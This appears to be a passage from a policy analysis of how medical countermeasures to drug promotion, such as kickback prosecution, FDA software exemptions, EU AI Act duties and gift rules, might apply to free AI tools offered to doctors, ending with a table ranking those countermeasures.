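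In that survey, only 14% of 1,003 GPs used scribes, compared with 40% in Derksen's survey about a month later. Use cannot plausibly have nearly tripled in that time, so the gap must come mostly from who answered. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, and their sample was younger and more male than the profession. The estimates are too far apart to show whether the notice reduced scribe use, and neither survey can show what effect the registry had.

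In Derksen's survey, 63% of current users had picked their scribe on a colleague's recommendation and 26% because the practice had commissioned it. Only 10% mentioned an approach from the vendor. A vendor that wins over a few GPs can evidently rely on them to do much of the selling.

Other British evidence suggests that GPs worry about AI tools to a similar extent whether their practice provided them or they obtained them themselves. RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports that, in a survey of more than 2,100 GPs, 13% used tools provided by their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves and 4% used both. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that clinical errors concerned 69% of those using tools selected by their practice and 70% of those using their own. These figures give no sign that doctors trust a tool more because their employer chose it, though worrying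 about errors does not mean that doctors check for them.

### Prosecuting kickbacks

The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to offer or accept anything of value in return for ordering or recommending goods or services that a federal health programme pays for. Prosecutors used it against Practice Fusion and Purdue. A company that settles such a case often signs a corporate integrity agreement with the health department's inspector general. For about five years, it must train its staff, pay for outside reviews and report violations. In exchange, the government doesn't bar it from selling to Medicare, a ban that would ruin most drug companies.

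Some companies broke the law again after signing integrity agreements. Pfizer signed one in 2004, when it settled a case over the epilepsy drug Neurontin, which a subsidiary had promoted for unapproved uses. In 2009 it paid $2.3 billion over its promotion of other drugs, some of it while the agreement was in force. Purdue's five-year agreement followed its 2007 guilty plea over the marketing of OxyContin. The agreement ended in 2012, and Purdue began talking to Practice Fusion the next year. These cases are notorious, while companies that behaved better attract little attention, so the cases don't show that integrity agreements usually fail.

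Prosecution does not necessarily change what doctors do, either. In a 2011 Health Affairs study of Neurontin prescriptions, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that the prosecution had not deterred the drug's unapproved use. By the time a case ends, doctors may be prescribing a drug in a particular way out of habit, even without promotion.

The kickback law would clearly apply if a drug company secretly paid an AI vendor to recommend its product to doctors treating Medicare patients. It probably doesn't apply to most free accounts. OpenAI gives doctors a chatbot, but Medicare doesn't pay OpenAI when those doctors write prescriptions, so the gift doesn't induce a purchase that the law covers. The law is therefore better suited to policing sponsorship than seeding. Prosecutors would also need evidence of a sponsorship deal, which they had in Practice Fusion's emails. Without such emails,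 investigators might have to infer sponsorship from the model's answers.

### Which software the FDA regulates

Regulators could instead require vendors to prove that a tool works before doctors use it. In the United States that depends on whether the software is a medical device. Congress exempted some clinical software in 2016, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Hooper Lundy set out the tests. To be exempt, a program must meet all four:

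1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these tests in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. The agency will now not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA also dropped automation bias and time pressure from the factors it weighs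 under the third test, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation", and the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

The FDA still regulates medical AI. It treats programs that read scans as devices, and in the spring it rejected a petition from the AI company Harrison.ai to loosen the rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026).

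Tools like OpenEvidence fit the exemption well, mainly because they cite their sources. The fourth test requires only that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A vendor can therefore avoid having to prove its tool's accuracy by providing citations, even if doctors open them only when an answer surprises them. The FDA could largely fix this problem by asking vendors for data on how often users look at the sources.

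### European duties and OpenEvidence's withdrawal

European device rules have no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body. Under the EU's AI Act, a device that needs this assessment also counts as a high-risk AI system. A search engine for medical papers is not a device, but one that also recommends a treatment might be.

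The AI Act, passed in 2024, also puts duties on deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system in their work under their own authority. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, have trained people oversee the system, monitor its performance, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A doctor who runs her own practice and opens a free account would be a deployer herself. She could follow the instructions, but the vendor would hold the logs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so vendors did not know exactly when those duties would apply.

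On 27 April 2026 OpenEvidence cut off access from the EU and the UK. Nobes and colleagues note that it cited "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems". The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but Vera Health's *OpenEvidence Alternatives Europe 2026* (2026) says the company's notice mentioned it only as one rule among others. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reported that the company also used the notice to invite users to "make their voice heard". Doctors who had grown used to a free product could then lobby for looser rules, much as Mount Sinai's doctors had pressed their hospital to adopt OpenEvidence.

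Nobody appears to have published figures on what these doctors did next. Vera Health, a rival vendor, wrote them a guide to the alternatives that recommended its own free tool, so one seeded product may have replaced another. Many doctors could also have turned to general chatbots, which may have helped or harmed patients, because studies disagree about whether OpenEvidence or general models are better. The rules may have pushed out a tool that cites medical research without reducing doctors' reliance on AI.

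British regulators may yet reduce the uncertainty, since the UK published recommendations for regulating AI in medicine in September 2026 (Craven, 2026, *UK unveils recommendations for regulating AI in medicine*). That month, OpenEvidence announced a partnership with Anthropic to reach physicians in low- and middle-income countries across Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*).

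### Ranking the countermeasures

The table ranks the countermeasures by the strength of the evidence from medicine, strongest first. The ratings are judgements. Effect sizes are hard to compare because some studies followed new drugs, which depend most on promotion, and others followed established ones. None of the figures measures patients' health.

| Countermeasure | Evidence in medicine | Size of effect on prescribing | Ease of transfer to AI |
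|---|---|---|---|
| Independent educational visits | Strong: dozens of randomised trials | Modest: 4 to 5 percentage points toward recommended practice | Medium: needs constant retesting and an independent funder |
| Approved lists backed by payment rules | Fairly strong: controlled comparisons, no randomisation | Large: 49% of patients switched drug, against 17% without the rules | Hard for free accounts, easier for tools that need patient records |
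| Hospital limits on sales visits and gifts | Moderate: one large controlled comparison of centres that chose their own rules | Small: promoted drugs lost 1.67 points of market share | Medium: a hospital can ban referral payments and refuse drug ads |
| Public disclosure of payments | Moderate: several controlled comparisons with differing results | Very small: a few per cent at most | Easy for advertising income, of little use for free accounts |
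| Gift rules during training | Limited: a few comparisons between graduates | Modest: 2 to 4 points less for some promoted drugs, no clear effect for others | Fairly easy on campus, but students can open accounts elsewhere |
| State bans on gifts | Limited: three states and four new drugs | Large: market shares 39% to 83% lower | Hard: needs new laws that cover free accounts |
| Prosecution and integrity agreements | Weak: individual cases | No clear effect | Hard: suits hidden sponsorship, not free accounts |
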